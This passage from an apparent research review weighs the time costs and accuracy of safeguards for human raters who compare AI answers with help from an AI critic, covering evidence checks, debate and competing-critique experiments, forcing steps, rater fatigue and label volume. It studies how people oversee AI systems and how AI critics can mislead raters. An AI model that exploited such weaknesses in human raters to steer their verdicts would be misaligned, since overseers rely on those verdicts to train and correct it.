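A rough calculation shows why raters on piece rates might skip a check. If a rater normally earns $15 an hour, a 33-second check costs about 14 cents in lost earnings. If the critic is wrong on one item in ten and checking always exposes the error, the rater must earn about $1.40 per error caught to break even, or about $6.30 if each check takes 152 seconds.

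People seldom click optional links. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people using ChatGPT clicked about 12% of its references, and the rate was no higher for other systems. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one during the whole experiment.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, got far more checking by putting the evidence in the same window. Their 208 participants judged eight claims, each shown with an AI verdict and two documents that opened with a click. For every claim, 64% opened both documents, and only three people never opened any. Sessions averaged 30 minutes, including instructions and a questionnaire, so each claim took less than four minutes on average. Written explanations made people less thorough. Without one, 83%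 opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

Participants still accepted 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts, and explanations did not significantly change that rate. The effect of the evidence is unclear because every group had it. Participants could also reject a verdict by choosing "do more research" without doing any, which may have made them look more cautious than raters who must commit to an answer.

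### When the AI chooses the evidence

Letting an AI gather the evidence can save a lot of time. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students reviewed scientific papers. Working alone, they took 96 minutes a paper and found 5.6 of the issues on a reference list. With a report from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they took 34 minutes and found 7.1. With a report from FactReview, a system that links its judgments to evidence, they took 25 minutes and found 9.4. The comparison between the two reports matters most for a rater who already has a critic, and it suggests that evidence needn't add time if it replaces less useful commentary.

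But the AI's selection can mislead raters even when the quotation is accurate. Suppose the AI quotes the line where answer B compares folder names but leaves out the line above it, which works out the file's true location. The critic's false objection then looks proven, and every rater who relies on the quotation will make the same mistake.

The experiments also show that the selection can leave out evidence people need. Si and colleagues' ten paragraphs contained all the necessary sentences for 81.5% of claims. On the rest, people were less accurate, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%. Raters and critics that depend on the same search can therefore make errors on the same items.

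Incomplete evidence can also make people too suspicious. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people given three passages accepted 65% of the answers, although 70% were right. They may have taken a missing passage as a sign that the answer had no support. For lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, they were less accurate with the passages than with the full text, but the difference was not significant.

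Highlighting carries a similar risk. *HoT* (2025), which tested highlighted facts in AI reasoning, reports that they helped people verify answers faster, but it also cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate. The appearance of evidence can also persuade people. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants trusted documents more when they contained statistics, even though they didn't know where the documents came from.

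One remedy is to rank the evidence and keep all of it available. Alt and colleagues order the candidate sentences so that raters can stop once they have enough evidence, or read on if they have doubts. Their main score is 1 when a reader gets enough evidence without reading any unnecessary sentences, and 0.5 when the reader has to read one. The best methods averaged 0.75. In a small user study, people read fewer sentences and reached more accurate verdicts with the ranking than with a fixed selection.

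The benefit of checking evidence may not last. Jain and colleagues found that as raters improved with practice, even plain evidence stopped helping and more leading forms of help became harmful. A team that measures the benefit only in the first week could keep spending raters' time on the check after it has stopped helping.

### A five-claim answer

Suppose two answers describe Voyager 2's visit to Neptune. Both give the date, the distance of closest approach, the later pass by the moon Triton and the discovery of a magnetic field. They disagree on a fifth claim. Answer A says no other spacecraft has visited Neptune, and answer B says one has. The critic wrongly supports B.

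The table breaks the checking of one claim into steps. The totals are close to the 143 seconds that Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters took and the 33 seconds for three passages in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, plus two seconds for recording the passage. The split within each total is only illustrative.

| Step | Rater does everything | AI finds the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the claim | 10 s | 2 s |
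| Find a source | 60 s | 3 s |
| Read it | 55 s | 18 s |
| Decide | 18 s | 10 s |
| Record the passage | 2 s | 2 s |
| **One claim** | **145 s (2.4 min)** | **35 s (0.6 min)** |
| **All five claims** | **725 s (12.1 min)** | **175 s (2.9 min)** |
| **Decisive claim only, with 15 s to identify it** | **160 s (2.7 min)** | **50 s (0.8 min)** |

If a comparison takes two minutes with the critic alone, a rater completes 30 an hour. That falls to about four if the rater checks all five claims unaided, and to 13 if they check only the decisive one. If an AI fetches the passages, the rater completes 12 an hour checking all five claims and 21 checking only the decisive one. Checking only the decisive claim therefore saves about as much time as having an AI find the evidence for all five, and doing both saves the most.

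The shortcut is safe here because the other four claims are the same in both answers, so an error in those claims can't change which answer is better. It would be much riskier if the rater were scoring a single answer for accuracy. If each of the four unchecked claims had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there would be a 34% chance that at least one was wrong.

The rater, or a program that lists the differences between the answers, should also pick the decisive claim. If the critic picks the claim, it can direct the whole check to a point that doesn't matter, such as the date of the flyby, and leave its own mistake about the number of spacecraft unchecked.

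## What do competing critiques cost to read and weigh?

An evidence check helps when a source or test can settle the point, but a developer can use competing critiques when the point depends on an argument. Reading a short opposing critique seems to take about half a minute, while judging a full written debate takes around ten minutes. In experiments, short arguments have not improved overall accuracy. Accuracy has been about ten percentage points higher with full debates than with a single adviser, but that adviser was wrong half the time.

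### What the second critique changes

In the file-opening comparison, a second critic, told to defend answer B, might write: "B finds the file's true location and compares it folder by folder, so it rejects /safedir_old, which A accepts because it compares only the opening characters." The rater now knows that the first critic's objection is disputed and which lines of code to look at.

The rater has to read a second critique, find where it conflicts with the first, and decide which is right. This takes longer than agreeing with a single critic, which some raters would have done in a few seconds.

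The second critique also changes the kind of mistake raters make. Extra ratings can't remove an error that raters share, but if five raters can't decide between two critiques and guess, their errors are independent and tend to cancel out. This advantage disappears when the wrong critique is more persuasive, because most of the raters will then make the same error.

### Short arguments under a time limit

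*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested the quickest version of competing critiques that researchers have timed. Crowd workers chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story of roughly 5,000 words, and they could look at the story for only 90 seconds. Hired writers had argued for each answer in at most 500 characters and picked up to three supporting quotations. Workers took a median of 57 seconds with the arguments and quotations, 54 with the quotations alone, and 69 with just the story.

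The quotations raised accuracy by four to ten points, depending on the type of question. Adding the arguments didn't raise it further. They took only three extra seconds, which is far too little time to read two paragraphs, so workers must have skimmed them or read them instead of searching the story. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them misleading, which partly explains why the arguments added so little time.

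Those arguments did not respond to each other, which may be why they failed. In a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers added a rebuttal to each argument. In a pilot without a deadline, the more accurate half of the judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening arguments and 56 more on the rebuttals, which would cut output from about 49 judgments an hour to 28. Some pilot judges saw only quotations, so the full arguments may take longer.

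The rebuttals didn't help either. In the main experiment, judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could consult the story. Those who read both rounds were right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those who saw only quotations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Longer debates, with the source hidden

Later experiments hid the source from the judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same kind of story questions and recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software had confirmed as exact. In comparison sessions, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of single-adviser sessions.

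The team also describes debates as more efficient because they were 68% as long as sessions with a single adviser. That figure matches the ratio of rounds, which averaged 2.7 for debates and 4.0 for the single adviser. But each round of debate contained more text, and multiplying average rounds by average text per round makes debates only about 11% shorter. The team reports no clock times. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debates lost their accuracy advantage, scoring 78% against 80% for single advisers.

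Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing from one AI adviser, and 60% with no help. Judges who could question the debaters between rounds did no better than those who only read the transcript, so a labeling team can probably skip the questioning.

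Khan and colleagues mention over a thousand hours of judging and 6,476 judgments, but they don't report a time per judgment. If those hours cover all the judgments, each took a little over nine minutes on average. Reading 900 words takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, which leaves more than half the time for weighing the case and explaining the verdict.

A more recent experiment used questions on which people already had opinions, rather than fiction. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 Americans to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block less than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were skeptics. Participants recorded a judgment, went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers, then judged again. Both formats took about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from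 63% to 70% with two opposing advisers and fell from 61% to 60% with one.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. All 68 participants did the single-adviser sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, partly for their thoughtful engagement. Initial accuracy was similar in both sets of sessions, but the debate judges had more practice and were probably more careful.

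| Experiment | Time or length per judgment | Accuracy with competing arguments | Accuracy in the comparison group | What judges could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 57 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% (quotations only) | The story, for 90 seconds |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 73 + 56 seconds (pilot) | 72% | 75% (quotations only) | The story, for up to five minutes |
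| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 1,000 words | 84% | 74% (one adviser) | Exact quotations |
| Khan and colleagues | Up to 900 words, about 9 minutes | 88% | 78% (one adviser) | Exact quotations |
| Rahman and colleagues | About 11 minutes | 70% | 60% (one adviser) | Passages from web pages, some of them false |

### Why the ten-point gain may not carry over

The three debate experiments differ from a labeling team's situation in two ways. One difference makes competing critiques look less demanding to read and weigh, and the other makes them look more useful.

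The single adviser could write as much as the two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's character limit, and Khan and colleagues allowed the adviser 300 words a round, compared with 150 for each debater. The ten-point difference therefore came at roughly equal reading time. A team whose critic already writes 200 words could switch to two critics without adding text by asking each for 100 words. If the critic writes only one sentence, a second critic would add text, and these experiments don't measure the extra burden on raters.

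The adviser was also wrong half the time, whereas developers use critics that are usually right. In Rahman and colleagues' session counts, judges with one adviser ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. Judges who saw a debate were right in 70% of sessions overall. On these figures, a single adviser does better than debate once it is right more than about 70% of the time. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues' study of human debaters, in which wrong advisers misled judges 40% of the time, gives a break-even point of roughly 86%.

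If an adviser were right 95% of the time, Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges would be right 82% of the time with the adviser alone and 70% of the time with a debate. They would catch 37% of the adviser's errors without a debate and about 70% with one. This calculation assumes that judges would treat a reliable adviser as they treated an unreliable one, which they might not. Showing raters both sides makes them doubt good critiques as well as bad ones, which Si and colleagues also saw when they gave people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim.

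The balance may shift toward competing critiques as critics improve. Khan and colleagues found that, with an AI judge, more persuasive debaters made verdicts more accurate, while a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they moved from GPT-4 to skilled human debaters. A better arguer can mislead a judge who hears only one side, but in a debate faces an equally good opponent. All the AI debaters in these studies belong to the GPT-4 generation, and today's models are far more capable.

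### Is it quicker to judge critiques than answers?

A critique might save time by showing the rater where to look. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates, most of them experienced annotators, who answered multiple-choice questions, mainly from Chinese exams, at three levels. Some people answered a question directly. Others read and compared two people's answers before giving their own. At the next level, called a critique of critiques, people also read two of these comparisons, or critiques, before answering. The table gives the average minutes for each level, with accuracy in brackets.

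| Task | Answering | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 18.4 (49%) | 17.0 (58%) | 15.8 (61%) |
| Mathematics | 14.6 (66%) | 14.6 (83%) | 15.5 (91%) |
| Chinese reading | 17.8 (72%) | 13.9 (79%) | 10.3 (84%) |
| Figure puzzles | 16.7 (65%) | 16.0 (75%) | 15.0 (80%) |
| Civil service exam | 16.3 (70%) | 15.5 (84%) | 12.6 (86%) |

People judged critiques faster than answers on four of the five tasks, by one to almost four minutes, but took nearly a minute longer on mathematics. They were more accurate when judging critiques on all five tasks.

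These times cover only the last person in the chain. In the Chinese reading task, two people had already written answers and two more had written critiques, so the full chain took about 74 minutes of human work. To account for this, Wen and colleagues compare each critique of critiques with a majority vote among people who had judged only the answers, using about the same total effort. The advantage then shrinks to between zero and four points, so most of the improvement seems to come from the additional work rather than the critique format.

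If an AI writes the answers and critiques, the only human time needed is the rater's. The same participants judged the output of two Qwen models on harder mathematics and English questions. They took an average of 19.7 minutes to judge the AI's critiques, with 64% accuracy, and 20.6 minutes to judge its answers, with 62% accuracy. Judging a further level of critique took 18.2 minutes, and accuracy stayed at 64%. Each test had so few questions that chance could explain differences of this size. The critics were also free to agree with each other, and two critics told to disagree would probably take longer to judge.

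Even short critiques can take minutes to judge. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 hand-rated critiques of arguments about philosophy, politics and AI safety. Rating a short argument and its critique took about 5 to 15 minutes, a rate of 4 to 12 critiques an hour. Raters gave each critique seven scores, including how central its objection was and how well it succeeded, so choosing between two critiques might be faster.

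One of their examples shows why weighing critiques takes time. An argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored this critique at or near zero, because the premise only reports what someone believes. They gave almost full marks to another critique, worded very similarly, that places the hidden "ought" in the second premise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored the bad critique's strength at 0.9 out of 1. Raters can't settle a dispute like this by checking a quotation, so they have to work through the logic.

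### Workers who argue with each other

Before AI critics existed, crowd-work researchers got opposing arguments from other workers. In MicroTalk, a 2016 system, workers gave a label and a reason, then saw another worker's reason for the opposite label and could reconsider. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) rebuilt that procedure and compared it with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. Both methods apply only to disputed items, so they add no work to the rest.

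The workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The official guidelines are intricate. For example, they allow workers to infer that a national official lives in the country, but not that a city official lives in the city. Reading one opposing reason took 13.6 seconds, paid 5 cents, and raised workers' average accuracy by 6.8 points. A chat took 225 seconds, paid 50 cents, and raised it by 16.7 points.

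Workers who chatted had about one discussion per question, so they spent about 22 minutes in discussion for each additional correct answer, compared with about two and a half minutes for workers who read a single opposing reason. Neither figure includes training or the time spent writing the original reasons. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the time spent chatting to waiting for replies, a delay that an AI opponent would largely remove. It is unclear how much of either gain came from the arguments, because no group simply looked at the questions again.

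The brief version worked better here than the short arguments did in Parrish and colleagues' experiments, likely because these workers could see the whole sentence and the rules, so they could test an opposing reason in seconds. Chen and colleagues made this easier by rewriting the guidelines as five rules with short names, and workers used those names in 70% of their chats.

Chatting did even better on a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, where a reason written in advance can't rebut every alternative. Accuracy rose from 67% to 99%, and each chat took about two minutes. But only 12 workers took part, and they answered just seven questions. Comparisons of AI answers usually have only two options, so they are closer to the sentence task.

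### Confusion, and the case for short quotations

Two persuasive critiques could confuse a hurried rater more than one would, because the rater has more to read, less time for the answers themselves, and no obvious choice at the end. Some evidence supports this worry. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges had stopped too early in a third of the debates they got wrong, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. Hurried raters may also favor arguments that are longer or contain more quotations. In Parrish and colleagues' one-round experiment, each additional quotation made workers about four points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and longer arguments had a slight advantage too.

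Judges who had time were rarely confused by debates. Khan and colleagues read every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and found that 9% of them, or about 1% of all debates, were hard to follow even for an attentive reader. Inattention contributed to the wrong verdict in about 3% of debates and 2% of single-adviser sessions. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, three-quarters found debates easier to judge than single advisers. But the judges were trained, and the researchers had selected them for their agreement and clear explanations, so these results are weak evidence about crowd workers with quotas.

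A developer can limit the confusion by keeping both critiques short, making them equal in length, and requiring quotations that software can check. Khan and colleagues did all three, and 81% of the surveyed judges said they relied mostly on the quotations. Their AI judge was least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with both, and most accurate with quotations alone. Parrish and colleagues' human workers were also most accurate with quotations alone, so the arguments seem to help whoever is defending the wrong answer.

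Shortening the arguments probably reduces judges' accuracy only slightly. Across Khan and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 models, judges were right in 86% to 92% of debates, even though one experiment included some arguments of about 100 words and others of more than 300. Judges may not welcome shorter arguments, since 56% of those surveyed said longer ones were easier to judge.

Checking quotations also has limits, because an exact quotation can still be poorly chosen. In two-thirds of the debates that went wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. The source can also be false. Rahman and colleagues deliberately gave their debaters misinformation sites to cite alongside reliable ones, which may be one reason their judges reached only 70%.

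These studies suggest roughly how much competing critiques would reduce output if a comparison takes two minutes with one critic. Parrish and colleagues' judges spent 73 seconds on two opening arguments, or about 37 seconds each. At that rate, one opposing critique would reduce output from 30 labels an hour to about 23. Adding a rebuttal from each side would reduce it to about 17, and full debates like those of Khan and colleagues or Rahman and colleagues would reduce it to about six. The gains over a single adviser come from those long debates, while the short arguments that a labeling team would have time for have mostly been tested on hurried people. None of these experiments measures how much a pair of 100-word critiques with checked quotations would help an unhurried rater compare two AI answers.

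## Do the extra steps annoy or tire raters, and do raters then avoid them?

People in experiments found forcing steps a little more complicated than ordinary screens, but they didn't clearly dislike them or find them more tiring. The evidence for avoidance is better. When one answer takes more work than the other, people give it less often. Most of these findings come from sessions of an hour or less, so they are weak evidence about people who rate answers all day.

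Annoyance, tiredness and avoidance don't always go together. A rater comparing the two file-opening functions may resent choosing before seeing the critique but still read the code carefully. Another may not mind the step but read less carefully by the two-hundredth comparison. A third may be neither annoyed nor tired but choose at random because that is the fastest way to bring up the critique. A questionnaire would reveal annoyance. Tiredness would show up as falling accuracy over a session, and random clicking as first choices that are right no more often than chance.

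### How people rated forcing steps

Much of what researchers say about annoyance comes from Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meal photographs. They recruited 260 people on Mechanical Turk and analyzed the results of 199. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different screen in each block, and then rated their agreement with several statements about each screen from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The last column of the table combines the results for their three forcing designs (the button, the 30-second wait and the judge-first step).

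| Measure | No AI | AI's suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
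| Trust in the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

When the AI was wrong, a forcing step more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, though people without AI still did much better. Across all meals, the step made no significant difference to accuracy. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the averages imply that people with a forcing step found the right ingredient on those meals about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the explanation at once. This drop seems to have roughly offset the gain on meals where the AI was wrong.

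Of the four ratings, only complexity differed significantly between forcing and plain explanations. Preference and difficulty were about the same. People minded losing the AI altogether much more, and rated the task without it as clearly harder and less appealing. The three forcing designs got similar ratings, even though the waiting screen could add six and a half minutes to a block in a study that took 15 minutes on average. However, only about 45 people saw each design, which is too few to detect a modest difference.

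Other papers often describe this experiment's result as stronger than it was. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites the experiment in a remark about frustrating steps, but Buçinca and colleagues didn't ask about frustration. They do report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Apart from the complexity rating, their evidence for the trade-off is correlational. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust it less, like the system less and find the task harder.

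Those correlations don't show that forcing caused the dislike. Someone who notices that the AI has misidentified the main ingredient has a good reason to trust it less, whatever the interface. People who liked the system more were also worse at finding the ingredient when the AI was right, so some of the favorable ratings may have come from people who weren't trying very hard.

The experiment also provides little evidence on whether raters avoid the extra steps. The researchers excluded 49 people who had chosen an ingredient that wasn't on the plate in more than 55% of the questions. This was a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it also removed the people most likely to click through a safeguard without thinking. The researchers didn't list time per item among their measures, so readers can't compare the ratings with the delay each design caused.

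### People who enjoy hard thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also split their participants by "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. They concluded that forcing mostly benefited the half who scored higher, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly raised the share who found the right ingredient in both halves, from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half. The halves differed more on the full answer, which also required the best replacement. The higher half improved from 2% to 11%, while the lower half's rise from 3% to 6% could have been chance.

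The ratings differed more clearly. In the higher half, forcing lowered preference from 3.75 to 3.44 and trust from 3.89 to 3.56. In the lower half, it had no significant effect on any rating. Yet the people in the higher half, who enjoy thinking, had more need of the step. With plain explanations, they had followed the AI to the wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. A labeling team that drops a step because its most thoughtful raters complain about it could therefore be removing one that helps them.

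Other experiments suggest that need for cognition matters. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies, with 264 and 210 people, in which the AI's suggestion came with a full explanation, part of one or none. Partial explanations, which were meant to make people work out the rest, reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

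Raters' attitudes to AI may matter more than the design of the extra step. Beck and colleagues surveyed some participants about these attitudes a week before the participants checked the emissions figures. People who were more skeptical of AI missed fewer of its errors and were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity.

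### Does the work become more tiring?

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* measured workload more thoroughly. In sessions of about an hour, 214 people reviewed five AI-written drafts, each with the AI's plan for writing it. One group first had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. After each draft, participants rated their workload, including mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Average workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

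People given the assumptions exercise also tried several steps of the plan on average, although one was enough to continue. In separate interviews with 12 people, only one preferred having no exercise. Some people complained. One called the assumptions exercise "more annoying than helpful", and another said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process".

It's unclear whether the exercises were worth even this small burden. Alone or combined, they did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with the control group. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the raw averages, but its odds of being accurate were lower than the control group's after adjusting for differences between people and tasks. Participants rated the two exercises combined as the most helpful, which suggests that raters' opinions are a poor guide to whether a safeguard works.

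### What happens over a long series of items

Five drafts are too few to show how people behave after hundreds of comparisons. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested whether a long series of tasks leads people to rely more on an AI. Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. An AI's prediction appeared above each biography. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction per block, so the team could measure overreliance in each block.

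Among people who did all the blocks in one sitting, the fitted trend in overreliance rises from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while time per biography falls from about 24 seconds to 10. This pattern looks like tiredness, but people may also have come to trust an AI that was right four times out of five. To separate the two explanations, the researchers had other participants take at least an hour between blocks.

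The breaks did not clearly help. Overreliance still rose among people who saw explanations of the AI's predictions, and it fell slightly among those who didn't. In the fitted trends, overreliance was higher on average with breaks than without, but a comparison of participants' individual rates found no significant difference. The short sessions may also have been tiring, since participants complained about how many there were. The cause of the rise therefore remains unclear, which matters to a labeling team because more breaks might help tired raters but would do little for raters who have learned to trust the critic too much.

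Beck and colleagues' participants also sped up, from an average of 71 seconds per table on the first three to 48 on the other seven. They may have become more practised or less careful. It's unclear which, because everyone saw the same three tables first and the software didn't record the order of the rest. The team adds that ten tables may have been too few for tiredness to have an effect.

Speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 Setswana tweets without AI suggestions. Agreement among the students, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The median time between labels also fell, from about 20 seconds in training to under 9. But the biggest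 gain in speed came early, while agreement was still high, and agreement dropped most sharply after speed had leveled off.

As the weeks passed, two of the students also gave the same label several times in a row more often, which the researchers interpret as labeling on autopilot. However, the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students had worked. When all three labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time apply similar standards. Agreement that high could also mean that the students compared notes, although they were told to work independently. Later batches were more spread out and overlapped with university deadlines, so the decline can't be attributed to tiredness alone.

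The largest study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline in accuracy. It analyzed about nine million pieces of work that people on Mechanical Turk had done over three to nine months. Some described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about images, and others checked those answers. The table shows the accuracy of workers who completed at least 100 tasks, at the beginning and end of their time on a job.

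| Job | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The busiest 1% of image describers worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days, which is strong evidence that repetitive labeling need not wear people down. But they could stop whenever they felt tired or bored, which a rater on a fixed shift can't do. The averages also cover each person's whole time on the job, so they could hide a dip at the end of every long session. And the describers saw no AI suggestion, so they had no easy way to save effort by agreeing with one.

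A second experiment in the same paper varied how accurate 1,134 workers had to be for their work to count. Workers who already met the standard carried on as before, and those who fell short tended to leave. If raters react to a demanding safeguard in the same way, some may quit while the quality of the remaining labels looks steady. Kutlu and colleagues faced the same selection problem with their experienced workers.

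### What preference datasets leave out

Real preference data could settle this, but the available datasets usually lack records of breaks and workload. Some also lack reliable rater IDs, which are needed to follow one person through a shift.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly concerned with distress. They propose that raters under strain may come to prefer comforting answers, and they present this as a hypothesis to test. Their calculation applies equally to tiredness:

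share preferring an answer = usual share + (fraction of ratings affected × size of the shift)

Suppose tired raters are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the answer the critic favors, and they make a fifth of all ratings. If two answers are equally good, the one the critic favors will get 53% of the votes instead of 50%. A reward model that fits these votes perfectly will score that answer 0.12 points higher. The difference is small for one pair, but training could reinforce it if the critic favors the same kind of answer in thousands of pairs. Hiring more raters who work the same long shifts won't remove the bias.

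Shared conditions also make the data less informative than the number of raters suggests. When raters work in groups of equal size and each contributes one rating, the standard correction is:

effective number of ratings = actual number / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the data are about as informative as 48 independent ratings. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters.

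A developer with access to rater IDs could use the method proposed by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, which uses timestamps alone to estimate how long each session lasted and when the gaps occurred, then checks whether choices drift within a session. To apply this to safeguards, the developer would also need to record the critic's verdict on each item and whether the rater had a safeguard. A rise in agreement with the critic late in a shift would be suspicious, particularly if it also happened on planted errors.

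### Avoiding the answer that takes more work

The clearest evidence of avoidance comes from Beck and colleagues' emissions task. About half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked the AI's as incorrect, while everyone could choose "correct" with a single click. The researchers excluded the first three tables from scoring, and four of the remaining seven figures were wrong.

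The people who had to type missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent.

The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject a figure, without making them better at spotting errors. Similarly, survey respondents start answering "no" more often when "yes" leads to follow-up questions. Some people may instead have looked for the right figure and found that the AI was correct, which would explain the fewer false alarms but not the additional missed errors.

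The effect on a labeling team would depend on how often its critic is right. If the critic is very accurate, preventing false alarms could raise overall accuracy even if the safeguard failed at its main purpose and raters caught fewer of the critic's mistakes.

The prospect of a bonus did not clearly help. Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or participants may already have been doing their best. Many of the remaining mistakes also took more than effort to catch, because they required specific knowledge. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules on emissions reporting.

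A developer could easily create the same imbalance by accident. Suppose raters have to spend 40 seconds explaining each disagreement with the critic, but don't have to explain agreement. At piece rates worth $15 an hour, each disagreement costs them about 17 cents in lost earnings. Asking for a reason after every choice removes the incentive to agree, but if a comparison normally takes a minute, output falls from 60 labels an hour to 36.

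A quicker option would be to ask raters for reasons on a random 15% of items, whichever answer they chose, and only after their choice is final. This would add an average of six seconds per comparison and leave output at about 55 labels an hour. Raters would no longer save work by agreeing with the critic. None of these experiments tried this arrangement, and a rater who had chosen carelessly could still invent a reason. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge whether the AI is right and a different group supply the corrections.

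### Going through the motions

Even when both answers take equal work, raters can complete a step without doing the thinking it is meant to prompt, for instance by pasting in a quotation they haven't read. Time pressure probably makes such shortcuts more tempting, as experiments by Swaroop and colleagues suggest.

Repetition may have the same effect. *The Privacy Placebo* (2026), a study of online consent forms, cites research on software warnings and permission requests in which repeated prompts made people pay less attention and click through. A rater might likewise start looking at a phone during a 30-second wait. This is only an analogy, because a warning interrupts what someone wants to do, whereas judging answers is the rater's job. But Buçinca and colleagues' participants encountered each forcing design only 13 times, and a rater finishing 45 comparisons an hour would exceed that in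 under 20 minutes.

A judge-first step makes this kind of decline fairly easy to detect because it records the rater's first choice. If first choices on items with known answers become less accurate over several weeks, the rater has probably stopped taking them seriously. A waiting screen provides no such evidence, because its log is the same whether the rater spent the 30 seconds reading the code or doing something else.

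## When are fewer, better-protected labels worth more than many quick ones?

Fewer, better-protected labels are worth more when the safeguard stops many raters from making the same mistake. If raters' mistakes are independent, extra labels average them out, and spending the hours on more labels often does more good than a slow safeguard. But if most raters follow the same wrong critique, extra labels make the result worse.

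### What a more accurate label is worth

The case for volume rests on a result that Angluin and Laird published in 1988. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a modern proof. It concerns a program that learns to sort items into two classes from labeled examples. Each label has the same chance, e, of being wrong, independently of the others. As long as e is below one half, the number of labels that is enough for a given accuracy grows in proportion to

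1 / (1 − 2e)²

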